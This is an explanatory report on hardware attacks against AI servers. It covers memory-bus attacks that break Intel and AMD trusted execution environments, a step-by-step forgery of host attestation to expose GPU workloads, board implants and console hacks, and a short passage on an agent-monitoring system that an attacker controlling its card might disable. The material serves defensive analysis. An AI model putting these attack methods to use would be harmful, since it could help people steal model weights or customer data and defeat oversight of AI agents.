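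Attackers may find it easier to disable monitoring than to feed it false readings. Researchers found more than 2,000 GPU servers with an NVIDIA monitoring tool open to anyone on the internet, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*. The tool reports memory use, power consumption and error events. A software flaw, which NVIDIA has fixed, let outsiders crash it.

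False reports matter most when the server's owner is the adversary. An inspector might use power readings to judge whether a data centre is secretly training a large model, and the owner could alter those readings on their way to the BMC. Readings from a meter that the inspector controls on the supply cable outside the rack would be much harder to falsify. To detect tampering by other attackers, administrators can compare the BMC's readings with those that the GPU sends to its driver over PCIe. An implant on the management bus changes only the BMC's copy, so the two sets of readings would differ.

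## What have devices on the memory bus shown?

A careful customer asks for an attestation report before sending a model or an invoice to someone else's server. The processor signs the report with a key the server's owner isn't supposed to have, so an owner who wants the customer's secrets has to falsify the report. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained such a key by monitoring a server's memory bus.

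Their attack, made public in October 2025, was the fourth in eleven months to break the TEEs of server processors through the memory modules or the memory bus. All four exploit a compromise that Intel and AMD made to encrypt very large memories.

### Same data, same address, same ciphertext

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) is an introduction to AMD's system for protecting virtual machines, the software-defined computers that customers can rent on a shared server. It explains that the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key and mixes the memory address into the calculation:

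*ciphertext* = Encrypt(*key*, *address*, *data*)

The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call such a method deterministic. Intel's servers use a similar method.

Suppose the payment assistant keeps a note of whether it has paid the plumber, and the note stays at one memory address. The ciphertexts in this table are invented and shortened.

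| Day | Address | Data | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1000 | NOT PAID | 7C E1 |
| Monday | 2000 | NOT PAID | 3A 90 |
| Tuesday | 1000 | PAID | D4 5B |
| Friday, after a new invoice | 1000 | NOT PAID | 7C E1 |

A listener on the bus can't decrypt these entries, but can see that address 1000 holds the same data on Friday as on Monday. If the listener knows that the first invoice was unpaid on Monday, the second must be unpaid on Friday. The listener can't tell whether the two Monday entries match, because identical data looks different at different addresses.

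Someone who can make the server store known data at address 1000 can also compile a dictionary matching ciphertexts to the original data. A note with two possible values needs only two entries. The method is impractical for data that could take any value, because the encryption works on 16-byte blocks and a full dictionary for one address would need 2¹²⁸ entries.

An attacker who can also write to memory doesn't need to understand the data. On Tuesday evening, after the assistant has paid, the attacker puts 7C E1 back at address 1000. The processor decrypts it to NOT PAID without any error, and the assistant sends the plumber a second £200. Copying 3A 90 there would fail, because decrypting it with the wrong address gives nonsense.

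### Why large memories lost their integrity and freshness checks

An earlier Intel design, SGX, prevented this. SGX protects a section of a program called an enclave, and it first appeared on ordinary PCs. It varied the encryption on every write, so writing the same data twice didn't produce the same ciphertext. It also checked that nobody had altered the data or replaced it with an old version.

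The freshness check gives each piece of memory a counter that changes whenever the processor writes to that memory. An integrity tag covers the data and the counter together, so old data doesn't match the current counter. But the counters are in memory too, so an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. To prevent this, a second layer of counters protects the first, a third protects the second, and so on, up to a few counters that never leave the chip. This structure is called an integrity tree.

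The tree takes up memory, and the processor has to fetch counters from several layers to check a single piece of data. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) say in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021, that each added layer lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of protected memory to a terabyte, which is 2,048 times as much. The tree would have needed four more layers, because three would multiply its coverage by only 512. Intel removed the tree instead, leaving only the small delay that encryption adds to each memory access.

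For AI the extra capacity is hard to do without, since a model with a trillion one-byte weights fills about a terabyte.

Intel's engineers acknowledge in their comparison of the two designs that the new one gives up integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. The new design keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and can't watch it change, but an implant that stays on the bus will see it change all the time.

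In the same paper, Johnson and colleagues write that the link between two processors in one server gets encryption, integrity protection and replay protection. Replay protection takes much less overhead there than in memory, because the two ends can number their messages.

Intel did add lower-overhead defences against software attacks. The main worry was an alias, a second address for the same physical location in memory. An attacker's program can use an alias to get around the checks on the protected address. Intel used a spare bit in the memory's error-correction data to mark anything an enclave had written, which exposes attempts to reach it from ordinary memory. For aliases inside the protected area, Johnson and colleagues say they could add no hardware to detect them while the server is running. Trusted firmware looks for them during start-up instead.

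### Two attacks that redirect memory

In BadRAM, the earliest of the four, the attacker tampers with a memory module before the server starts. Each module has a small chip that stores its size, which the computer reads. If the attacker increases the stored size, the processor uses addresses that don't physically exist, which the module handles as aliases of real ones. The attacker's software can then use an alias to copy a protected virtual machine's ciphertext and put it back later.

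Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) says the equipment costs about $10 and the method bypasses SEV-SNP, the latest version of AMD's protection. AMD disputed the claims, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. Intel's newer systems resisted the attack because of their check at start-up. *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' own summary, describes a similar check that AMD introduced in response. It also says that the original SGX, which has an integrity tree, stopped almost all of the attack. *When Memory Lies* (Wilke, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, mentions one remaining leak in that older design, the pattern of a program's writes.

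Battering RAM gets past the start-up checks. Some of the same researchers built an interposer that sits between a memory module and the processor. It can leave addresses unchanged while the server checks them, then create the alias afterwards. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of them work, says the device cost less than 50 euros.

The result depends on how the processor manages its keys. Johnson and colleagues explain that SGX encrypts every enclave on a server with the same key. An attacker can therefore run their own enclave and use an alias to read someone else's data, which the processor decrypts. Intel accepts that the researchers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will. AMD uses separate keys, so reading another customer's data through an alias should produce nonsense, and the attacker presumably has to rely on replay. In its bulletin on the attack, AMD still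 acknowledges a possible loss of both confidentiality and integrity.

Battering RAM also avoids having to rewrite data in the instant it crosses the bus. The interposer only changes where the data goes, and the attacker's software does the remaining work without that time limit.

### Two attacks that only listen

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the memory bus of a machine protected by SGX. They recorded the addresses that an enclave used, which SGX doesn't encrypt, and inferred information from the pattern. Such a set-up cost around $170,000, which defenders of TEEs could cite when they called physical attacks impractical.

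WireTap and TEE.fail brought the cost below $1,000. Both record ciphertexts and look for repetition to recover the key that a server uses for attestation. A dictionary of ciphertexts works against this random 256-bit key because of the way the software uses it. To sign a report, the software cuts its secret number into small pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from a short table of precomputed values. If each piece has four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number takes 64 choices. The attacker matches the ciphertext of each chosen value to one of the 16, learns four bits, and repeats this until the whole number is known. Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to do this.

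WireTap did this to SGX on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that getting a working key took less than 45 minutes. The researchers used forged reports against four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. In one case, they joined a test network and received the secret used to derive its encryption keys.

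TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 and to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. TDX requires a server with at least eight memory modules, which with DDR5 means 16 separate channels. The researchers could monitor only one channel, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted there.

AMD had recently added a feature that hides ciphertexts from the software that manages virtual machines. The feature doesn't hide them from a device on the memory bus, and the researchers extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's newest processors.

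| | BadRAM (2024) | WireTap (2025) | Battering RAM (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Once, to alter a memory module | To the memory bus during the attack | To fit an interposer, which then stays | To the memory bus during the attack |
| Cost of equipment | About $10 | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Active | Passive | Active | Passive |
| Memory | Not tied to one generation in principle | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
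| Systems broken | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Bypassed the protection of virtual machines | Extracted the attestation key and forged reports | Read and wrote SGX memory; compromised AMD virtual machines | Extracted attestation keys and forged reports, including for GPU work |

The work has passed academic review. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, included BadRAM in 2025, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists Battering RAM and TEE.fail in the symposium's 2026 proceedings. WireTap also appears to have been published at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a DDR5 version of Battering RAM.

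All four attacks require control of the server's privileged software as well as access to its memory. The server's owner has both. A spy who intercepts a delivery has a harder task, because a device on the memory bus is of little use until someone takes over the operating system. TEE.fail would also be hard to hide because it uses a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument for recording digital signals.

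BadRAM and Battering RAM are more worrying as secret implants. A module altered for BadRAM has no added part, so an inspector who compares the board with photographs would find nothing, although the newer start-up checks should detect the change. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM interposer can stay inactive on its module to avoid detection, but anyone who pulled the module out and knew what a normal one looked like could still see it.

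### How a forged host report exposes a GPU workload

A customer who rents a GPU in its protected mode normally checks two reports, one from the host processor and one from the GPU. TEE.fail showed that breaking the first can make the second almost worthless:

1. *The attacker extracts the host's attestation key.* The owner of a genuine Intel server taps the memory bus while Intel's own attestation software signs something. The ciphertexts reveal a key for which Intel has issued a certificate. In the researchers' tests, the server had all its security updates and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted.
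2. *The attacker forges the host's statement.* With the stolen key, the attacker can sign a report that a protected virtual machine is running exactly the software the customer expects. No such machine has to exist, and the forged report can come from a computer with no TEE.
3. *The attacker borrows a GPU's statement.* A real NVIDIA GPU in another computer produces a valid report, and the attacker presents it as coming from the GPU that will do the work. The customer relies on protected software on the host to prevent this kind of swap, but the attacker now controls that software.
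4. *The customer releases the data.* Both signatures are valid, so the customer sends the model's weights or the plumber's invoice. The work runs on an unprotected GPU, where the owner can read everything with ordinary software.

Chuang and colleagues carried this out on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

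The GPU's report was genuine, but the customer could not be sure that it described the GPU in use. The researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip or tap the accelerator's own memory (HBM), which stayed sealed in the GPU package. Their work is no evidence that someone can now intercept HBM traffic, though a customer who reads about "broken" GPU protection might conclude that.

The demonstration also applies less widely than the table might suggest, because it used an Intel host. Sakurai points out that an attacker can take the attestation key from SGX and TDX because those systems hold it in main memory. AMD's equivalent key presumably stays inside the processor, so an owner would have to attack an AMD host differently, for example by reading the customer's secrets directly from the virtual machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted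 the secret behind attestation reports on AMD's older Milan processors.

None of the four studies covers the Vera processor in NVIDIA's NVL72. Its host memory is on plug-in modules, so an owner could reach the connections, but finding out whether its encryption has the same weakness would require testing on a rack, probably for a long time.

Attackers don't always need to steal the attestation key either. On Secret Network, a blockchain that runs confidential programs in SGX, Chuang and colleagues took a private key from the enclave that held it and used it to get the network's master key. Better protection for the attestation key would not have prevented this. The same kind of attack could expose a model's decryption key if an AI company keeps it in host memory, although none of these studies tested this.

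### "Outside the threat model"

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the three attacks of 2025 work, but they say their products were never meant to stop them. Both companies exclude attacks on the memory bus from their threat models, which list the attacks a product should resist.

In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), published on 30 September, AMD says that Battering RAM is out of scope and that it plans no mitigation. AMD takes the same position on physical attacks in general in its response to TEE.fail four weeks later, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel refers readers to the paper by Johnson and colleagues and doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledges that the newer attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation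 Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but keeps the same position.

The companies have a fair point, because Intel published the limits four years before anyone exploited them, and a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud provider can reasonably trust the provider not to solder devices to the memory. BadRAM was fixed because firmware can detect a false module size, but fixing deterministic encryption requires new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update.

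But the exclusion removes much of the protection some customers think they are buying. Chuang and colleagues argue that server TEEs depend on the data centre for physical security, yet many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home, provided it passes attestation. An AI company takes a similar risk if it sends its weights to a little-known GPU rental firm because the attestation report looks right. The TEE may well keep the rental firm's software out, but the firm can still physically open the server.

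Intel says that the integrity mode of its memory encryption can provide additional protection against alias-based attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. It stores a 28-bit authentication code with each piece of data, in the spare bits that the memory module provides for error correction. Each guess at a code has about a one in 268 million chance of being correct.

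The claim is reasonable for a simple interposer that creates aliases. It can bring back old data but not the matching code, so the check fails. A more capable interposer could record the data and code together and replay both, and the processor would accept them because nothing in the code shows its age. Such a device would be considerably harder to build and remains theoretical.

The integrity mode does not protect against TEE.fail. The attack only reads memory traffic, so the code has no change to detect, and the ciphertexts still repeat. Chuang and colleagues ran it on a fifth-generation Xeon, one of the processors for which Intel recommends the mode. They would prefer to stop using deterministic encryption, but accept that doing so for a terabyte of memory needs more research. They expect attacks on the bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

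### Checking who owns the machine

In September 2026 Sakurai thought it was unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Intel had already dropped the PC version of SGX that resisted these attacks, partly because it was slow. Vendors and researchers have turned instead to checking who has possession of the server. If the attacks require someone to open the server, a customer can refuse to use any server that isn't held by an organisation it trusts.

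Ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software, but not the chip's location or owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, describes Intel's answer. The owner signs a statement that it owns a particular machine, identified by a unique number. The customer compares that number with the one in the machine's attestation data. *Mind the Gap*, from the blockchain research group Flashbots, says Intel designed the scheme specifically with physical attacks in mind.

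The comparison works even when an attacker has stolen an attestation key. Intel's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so a report forged with the key still identifies the attacker's own machine. If that machine isn't on the cloud provider's list, the customer rejects the report. In the GPU attack above, this would stop the fraud at the second step.

Several versions of the idea exist:

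- *AMD's version* is a signing key that AMD issues to registered cloud providers, which shows that a report came from one of their machines. It works only with SEV-SNP.
- *The Proof of Cloud Alliance* keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members may go and look at a machine in person before they vote to add it.
- *Sakurai's TEE Anchor* lets any organisation sign certificates for its own chips from Intel, AMD or Arm. In tests on Intel systems, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The Arm version has run only in emulation because no production hardware was available.

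These schemes should work well against the attacker in the blockchain cases, a stranger with a server on a workbench. They help an AI company confirm that its model is running at a large cloud provider and not at a reseller that claims to be one.

The provider's certificates do not protect against an implant in its own servers. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, whether through poor management or through hardware compromised in the supply chain. A server altered during shipping would still get a valid certificate when the provider registered it. If an inspector suspects the data centre's owner of cheating on an agreement, the owner's own certificate only confirms who owns the machines.

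## How far do encryption and authentication stop an implant?

Host memory is hard to protect partly because a memory module can't do cryptography; it only stores data and returns it on request. Most of the other important links in an AI server join two chips that can both compute with secret keys. Harrison and colleagues argue that on these links, an implant's size and position stop mattering once the chips have authenticated each other and protect everything they exchange.

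An implant on such a link can't read the order to pay the plumber £200, and the receiver rejects the order if the implant changes or replays it. This holds for both an interposer the size of a suitcase and a speck buried between the layers of the board. Size and position affect how easily an inspector with a camera can find the implant, but they don't help the attacker guess the key. The attacker has to get the key out of one of the chips instead.

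Stopping an interposer takes both encryption and authentication. If the GPU proves its identity but later messages have no protection, an interposer can pass the CPU's questions to the genuine GPU, return its answers, and then start altering messages. If the chips encrypt without checking identities, the interposer can agree on one key with the CPU and another with the GPU, and read everything they send. Sound protocols make a chip sign the values that produce the shared key, so its proof of identity applies only to that key.

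### The mistakes behind fifty attacks

Harrison and colleagues sort attacks on boards into six classes, five based on the mistake that made the attack possible and a sixth for attacks that didn't depend on a mistake.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Not checking stored code or data | Hudson's implant altered a BMC's firmware |
| Sending secrets between chips unencrypted | Hackers read the original Xbox's key from a bus |
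| Not checking the identity of a connected part | A doctored phone screen sent false touches |
| Not checking whether data changed on its way to a chip | An interposer replaced the fingerprints of programs on their way to a TPM |
| Not restricting devices that may be hostile | A router obeyed commands from an added microcontroller |
| None, because cryptography can't help | A few added parts switched off a cooling fan |

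A review of more than fifty attacks concluded that designers could have prevented most of them with well-known methods. Some of the targets had no protection. For example, voting machines from the early 2000s ran whatever software their memory chips contained, and one team of researchers made a machine play chess. Even most of the NSA's implants relied on avoidable weaknesses. Ordinary web encryption defeats an implant in a network socket, and a manufacturer can permanently disable the debugging port that another NSA implant used. The exceptions include devices that transmit the sound in a room or act as a location beacon. These devices only draw power from the computer, so the computer has no altered message to detect.

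Many papers on new ways of detecting implants cite Bloomberg's allegations and console modchips as motivation. Harrison and colleagues object that these cases show only that boards need defences, not that the existing defences are inadequate. They suspect that most of the affected manufacturers never tried to resist board tampering, because it costs money and customers weren't asking for it. The designers of the first TPM standard said openly that resisting such tampering wasn't one of their aims.

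The objection is fair, but the review can't show how well a carefully designed board would resist attack. Researchers and hobbyists tend to publish attacks on easy targets, so a collection of published attacks will include many on systems without cryptography. If manufacturers fix those systems, attackers will presumably turn to the weaknesses that cryptography doesn't cover. Better evidence comes from products whose makers tried to keep attackers out for years. Apart from some small microcontrollers, the only products in the review whose makers tried this and failed were the first two generations of Microsoft's Xbox.

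### Three generations of Xbox

A games console has to resist its own owner, as a rented AI server may have to.

The original Xbox's start-up protections failed repeatedly. Its first start-up program should have checked the integrity of the second, but a coding error made the check useless. After hackers published the console's decryption key, Microsoft changed the key and rewrote the check. The new key crossed the same traces as the old one, so hackers could read it in the same way. The new check used a cipher called TEA to calculate the second program's fingerprint, probably because the first program had to fit into 512 bytes. Changing certain bits in pairs can leave a TEA fingerprint the same. Hackers changed such a pair in a jump instruction, which sent the processor to their own code.

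The Xbox 360 had a much better design, but hackers still beat it by timing its byte-by-byte comparison and by sending a brief pulse down its reset line. Their modchips timed the pulse by watching output pins that showed how far start-up had progressed. Microsoft removed the traces from those pins, but the hackers worked around this. The last version of the board disabled the signals themselves, added random delays, repeated the important checks and filtered the reset line inside the chip. Harrison and colleagues report that these changes stopped the reset attack.

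A rough calculation shows why random delays and repeated checks help. Suppose a well-timed pulse defeats a check one time in a hundred. If the check starts after a random delay with 1,000 possible lengths, the chance falls to one in 100,000. If the console runs two such checks, each with its own random delay, the chance of defeating both is one in ten billion. At one attempt every two seconds, the average time to succeed rises from about three minutes to more than 600 years.

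The 360 encrypted its anti-piracy exchange with the disc drive, but early drives stored the key unencrypted in a separate memory chip and didn't check their own firmware. Hackers copied the key and put it into a drive with altered firmware. In a later version, Microsoft tried to block firmware changes by connecting a memory chip's write-protection pin inside the package, where it was harder to reach. Hackers drilled into the package and cut the wire. An AI server has the same problem if a well-protected GPU shares a key with a cheap part from which it can be extracted.

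For the Xbox One, Microsoft treated every signal from outside the main chip as suspect. A separate security processor inside that chip held the secrets, which no other part of the chip could read. In 2025 Harrison and colleagues knew of no tampering attack that worked on the console.

One appeared the following March. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes how Markus Gaasedelen, who couldn't use the reset line, instead had to interrupt the processor's supply voltage briefly, twice in quick succession. The first interruption made the processor skip the step that sets up its memory protection. The second disturbed the processor while it was copying data, making it jump to data that Gaasedelen controlled. TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

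Microsoft's defences lasted about twelve years, and according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the attack works only on the original version of the console and is impractical for widespread use. But Microsoft can't fix it with an update, because the faulty behaviour is in start-up code built into the silicon.

The hack also exposes a weakness in the six classes. Harrison and colleagues count voltage attacks on start-up checks as implementation errors, and therefore preventable. Some of the most careful engineers in the field didn't prevent Gaasedelen's attack, though it may have been preventable in principle. The owner of an AI server also controls its supply voltage, and the model inside may be worth far more than a console's games.

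### Which protections does an AI server have?

| Protection | What it encrypts | Where it detects changes | Where the keys are | Products | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Usually nothing | Start-up code | Checking key in the chip, signing key with the manufacturer | H100; often missing from older BMCs | Yes, on the H100 |
| SPDM | Its own session | Device identity and firmware | Identity key inside the GPU, session keys at both ends | H100, Blackwell | Only with a protected mode |
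| GPU confidential computing | Data and commands that cross PCIe | The same, apart from some queue information | GPU and the customer's virtual machine | H100, Blackwell | No |
| PCIe IDE | PCIe packets | PCIe packets | Hardware at each end of the link | Planned for Blackwell | No |
| NVLink encryption | Traffic between GPUs | Presumably the same traffic | Presumably the GPUs | Not the H100; expected for Blackwell, claimed for Vera Rubin | Unclear |
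| TPM sessions | Parts of commands and replies | Commands and replies | TPM and the software that uses it | TPM 2.0 | Rarely, as of 2018 |

Signed firmware comes first because every other protection depends on the chip running the right code. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a key that never leaves its premises. The chip needs only the matching public key to check the signature, so the board holds no secret for an implant to steal.

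Gu and colleagues describe a series of firmware checks on the H100. On some boards, an external security controller checks the firmware of a small security processor inside the GPU. That processor's unchangeable start-up code checks the same firmware again. The security processor then checks the first part of the firmware for the GPU's control processor, and that part checks the rest.

At both later steps, the GPU copies the firmware first and then checks the copy. This order should defeat the trick used in the counterfeit Cisco switches, because there is no second read for an implant to alter.

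A signature proves who made the firmware but doesn't prove that it is the latest version, so an attacker can install an old, validly signed version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the Xbox 360 recorded the oldest permitted version in fuses inside the chip, but hackers used the leaky comparison to bypass the restriction.

### How does a GPU prove its identity?

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard way for a device to prove its identity to the computer it connects to and agree on keys with it. In NVIDIA's design, the driver in the customer's virtual machine starts the exchange and the GPU's control processor responds. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the two derive from their shared secret. The keys differ by purpose and by direction, so a message from the GPU can't pass as a message to it.

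The customer's software also checks the GPU's attestation report. A chain of five certificates links the report to NVIDIA. The driver supplies some of these certificates. An attacker who had altered the driver could supply a false one at the top of the chain, so the software replaces the top certificate with its own copy. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. The report contains 64 records, including fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings.

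A valid report still doesn't rule out an implant on the board, unless the implant alters something that the GPU measures.

### How does an invoice reach a protected GPU?

In the H100's protected mode, the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly. The plumber's invoice has to pass through a staging buffer, an ordinary part of host memory that both sides can reach:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the invoice and calculates its tag.
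2. It puts the result in the staging buffer.
3. The GPU fetches it over PCIe, checks the tag, and decrypts the invoice into a protected part of its own memory.

The answer returns the same way. Each channel has a counter that goes up after every message and is used in the encryption, so the tag on a replayed message doesn't match.

The virtual machine keeps its copies of the keys in host memory, which the memory-bus attacks of 2025 could presumably reach but an implant on the PCIe link can't.

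A server's administrator can normally read and change a GPU's memory and control settings over PCIe. The protected mode also closes this simpler route. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control area. With the protection off, 7.94 per cent returned a value other than zero, compared with 0.02 per cent (1,042 positions) with it on. NVIDIA publishes little about what those 1,042 positions do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would help an attacker.

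### What did the analysis of NVIDIA's design find?

Gu and colleagues traced six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | What NVIDIA protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, which an attacker could change to reorder, repeat or skip commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents | Time taken, which hints at the size |
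| Reports of memory faults | Contents | The fact that a new fault has occurred |
| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Most queues and commands | The queue of the channel that sets up the others |
| Wiping of GPU memory | Commands, against changes only | Readable commands and unprotected "finished" signals |
| Customers' data and programs | Presumably everything important | Unknown |

These findings concern the information around the messages, which older parts of NVIDIA's software still leave unencrypted. None of them exposes prompts or model weights. An attacker who forged a "finished" signal might make the driver treat memory as wiped when it still held data, but Gu and colleagues do not describe a working attack. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information as well.

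An attacker can reach most of this without an implant. The staging buffers are in ordinary host memory, so the server's owner can read and change them with software.

The path in the last row of the table matters most to a customer because it carries the weights and the invoice. The software that handles this path is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could observe it only from outside. They saw it fetch encryption keys and call encryption functions, as it would if the protection works, but they couldn't confirm that it encrypts everything it should.

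### What does the protection cost?

The extra copying and encryption take time, and how much this matters depends on the work. If a job spends a share *f* of its time moving data between CPU and GPU, and protection makes those transfers *k* times slower, the job takes

(1 − *f*) + *f* × *k*

times as long as before. Suppose *k* is 5. A chat assistant that spends 2 per cent of its time on transfers takes 8 per cent longer, because a prompt and an answer are only a few kilobytes. A job that spends 40 per cent of its time on transfers, for instance because it keeps moving its KV cache to host memory and back, takes 2.6 times as long. One figure for "the cost of confidential computing" is therefore of little use unless it comes with a description of the workload.

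Researchers have done a good deal of work on how much encryption slows the hardware, and Gu and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 and 2025 on the performance of NVIDIA's protected mode. To avoid the slowdown, NVIDIA left the links between H100s unencrypted.

### Encrypting the PCIe link itself

PCIe has its own protection, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), in which the hardware at each end of the link encrypts packets as they leave and checks them as they arrive. Software no longer has to select which data to protect, which removes the risk of missing some. IDE would hide much of the queue information that the H100's design leaves readable to someone tapping the PCIe link.

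IDE is part of a larger change called Trusted I/O. Once a GPU has proved its identity through SPDM, the processor lets it read the customer's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. Packets from the GPU are marked as part of the trusted connection, and the IOMMU confines them to the memory assigned to that customer. The design, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO, needs support from both the processor and the GPU. The customer also has to trust the GPU more, because a GPU with compromised firmware would have direct access to private memory.

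Adoption has been slow. Blackwell was the first NVIDIA generation with plans for Trusted I/O, but Gu and colleagues found that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still supported only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux, which most AI servers run, gained initial support for PCIe link encryption (IDE) in February 2026, and its developers planned to add the rest in later releases. A buyer can't assume that a server uses IDE just because its chips are new enough.

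### Are the links between accelerators encrypted?

H100 servers don't encrypt the NVLink connections over which GPUs exchange intermediate results and gradients. NVIDIA's early software allowed only one protected GPU per virtual machine. It later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which lets a customer use several, but this mode encrypts only PCIe traffic. A server's owner who managed to tap the NVLink connections could read or change the data, and the customer's attestation checks would still succeed. At present the main obstacle is the difficulty of building such a tap.

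Gu and colleagues outline a way to protect this traffic with a separate key for each pair of GPUs. An eight-GPU server has 28 pairs and a 72-GPU rack has 2,556, so the number of keys is manageable. Encrypting the traffic fast enough is harder, because a Rubin GPU's NVLink connection is about 14 times as fast as its PCIe interface, and the encryption hardware would have to keep up without delaying the other GPUs.

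NVIDIA was expected to introduce NVLink encryption with Blackwell, and it claims that the protected environment in the Vera Rubin rack includes the links between GPUs. If that claim is true, and the protection also covers integrity and freshness, it would close the largest gap in the H100's design. An outside team would have to examine the rack, as Gu and colleagues did with the H100, before customers could rely on this protection.

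In September 2026 NVIDIA announced a platform to guard against hardware attacks and keep AI agents under control, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In October it described a wider design in which security software called Sentry runs on the BlueField-4 card, watches what AI agents do, and within milliseconds stops any agent that tries to leave its permitted boundary. Sentry could stop the payment assistant from opening an unauthorised connection. It might not detect an implant that changes a £200 payment to £900, because the assistant is allowed to pay the plumber.

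The design also relies more on the BlueField-4. Eclypsium used the same type of card to change a model's answers, so an attacker who controlled the card might now be able to disable the guard as well.

### Encrypted sessions with the security chip

The TPM 2.0 standard lets software open a protected session with the chip. The two sides can encrypt sensitive values, such as a disk key, and add a code to each command and reply to reveal any change. This would stop an interposer from reading the key or replacing the random numbers that the TPM supplies. But the feature is optional, and Harrison and colleagues cite a finding that almost no TPM driver used it in 2018. Support has probably improved since.

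Werling, Zahin and Seifert showed that a protected session doesn't stop an attacker from resetting only the TPM and sending it a false history. Harrison and colleagues think the underlying mistake is that the TPM accepts this history from any device. They suggest that the TPM should authenticate the processor first. Both ends of the link would then be authenticated, but a manufacturer would have to build this into the processor and the TPM.

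### What can't cryptography protect?

**Power, clocks and resets** reach a chip as plain voltages, so the chip has no signature to check. Designers can only make interference harder, with filters inside the chip, repeated checks and random delays. Simple filters may not be enough. Harrison and colleagues describe an experimental board called Chip.fail that disturbed the supply voltage of several common microcontrollers. The attack succeeded even on some whose makers had advertised their low-voltage detector as a defence.

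**Simple logic and analogue circuits** have no processor that could check a tag. In one experiment, researchers added a resistor, a capacitor and a transistor to a fan controller. After the circuit had run for a while, these parts pulled one of the microcontroller's inputs to zero volts, and the fan stopped. Signed firmware wouldn't have helped, because the microcontroller responded correctly to a false input. A dishonest board factory could also make a trace so thin that the current gradually wears it away and it fails months after delivery.

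**Availability** is outside the scope of NVIDIA's protected mode and of the processor protections it relies on. Integrity protection lets the receiver detect that a message has changed, but it can't recover the original. An implant that corrupts enough messages can make a link unusable. During training, this could hold up thousands of accelerators, because each waits for the others' gradients. The owners would know that something was wrong, but they would probably suspect a bad cable before an implant.

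**Traffic timing** remains visible on an encrypted link. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor. Those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a listener on the link could presumably estimate the answer's length by counting the bursts of traffic. Designers can hide such patterns by making every transfer take equally long, but this slows the short ones.

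**A replaced chip with valid keys** passes every check. Authentication shows that a chip holds a certain key, and the customer infers that the chip is genuine. That inference is wrong if someone has extracted the key from a real GPU and put it into a doctored one. On the H100, only one security engine inside the chip can read the identity key, so an attacker would probably have to open the package or find a flaw in that engine. Someone who works where the manufacturer loads the keys might be able to copy them more easily, and could copy many. A chip-level trojan needs no stolen key, because the manufacturer gives the altered chip a valid one.

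NVIDIA can cancel a stolen key's certificate, and customers' software will reject the chip the next time it checks. But NVIDIA first has to find out that someone stole the key, and a careful attacker would use the doctored chip on only a few machines.

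## Can electrical measurements reveal tampering?

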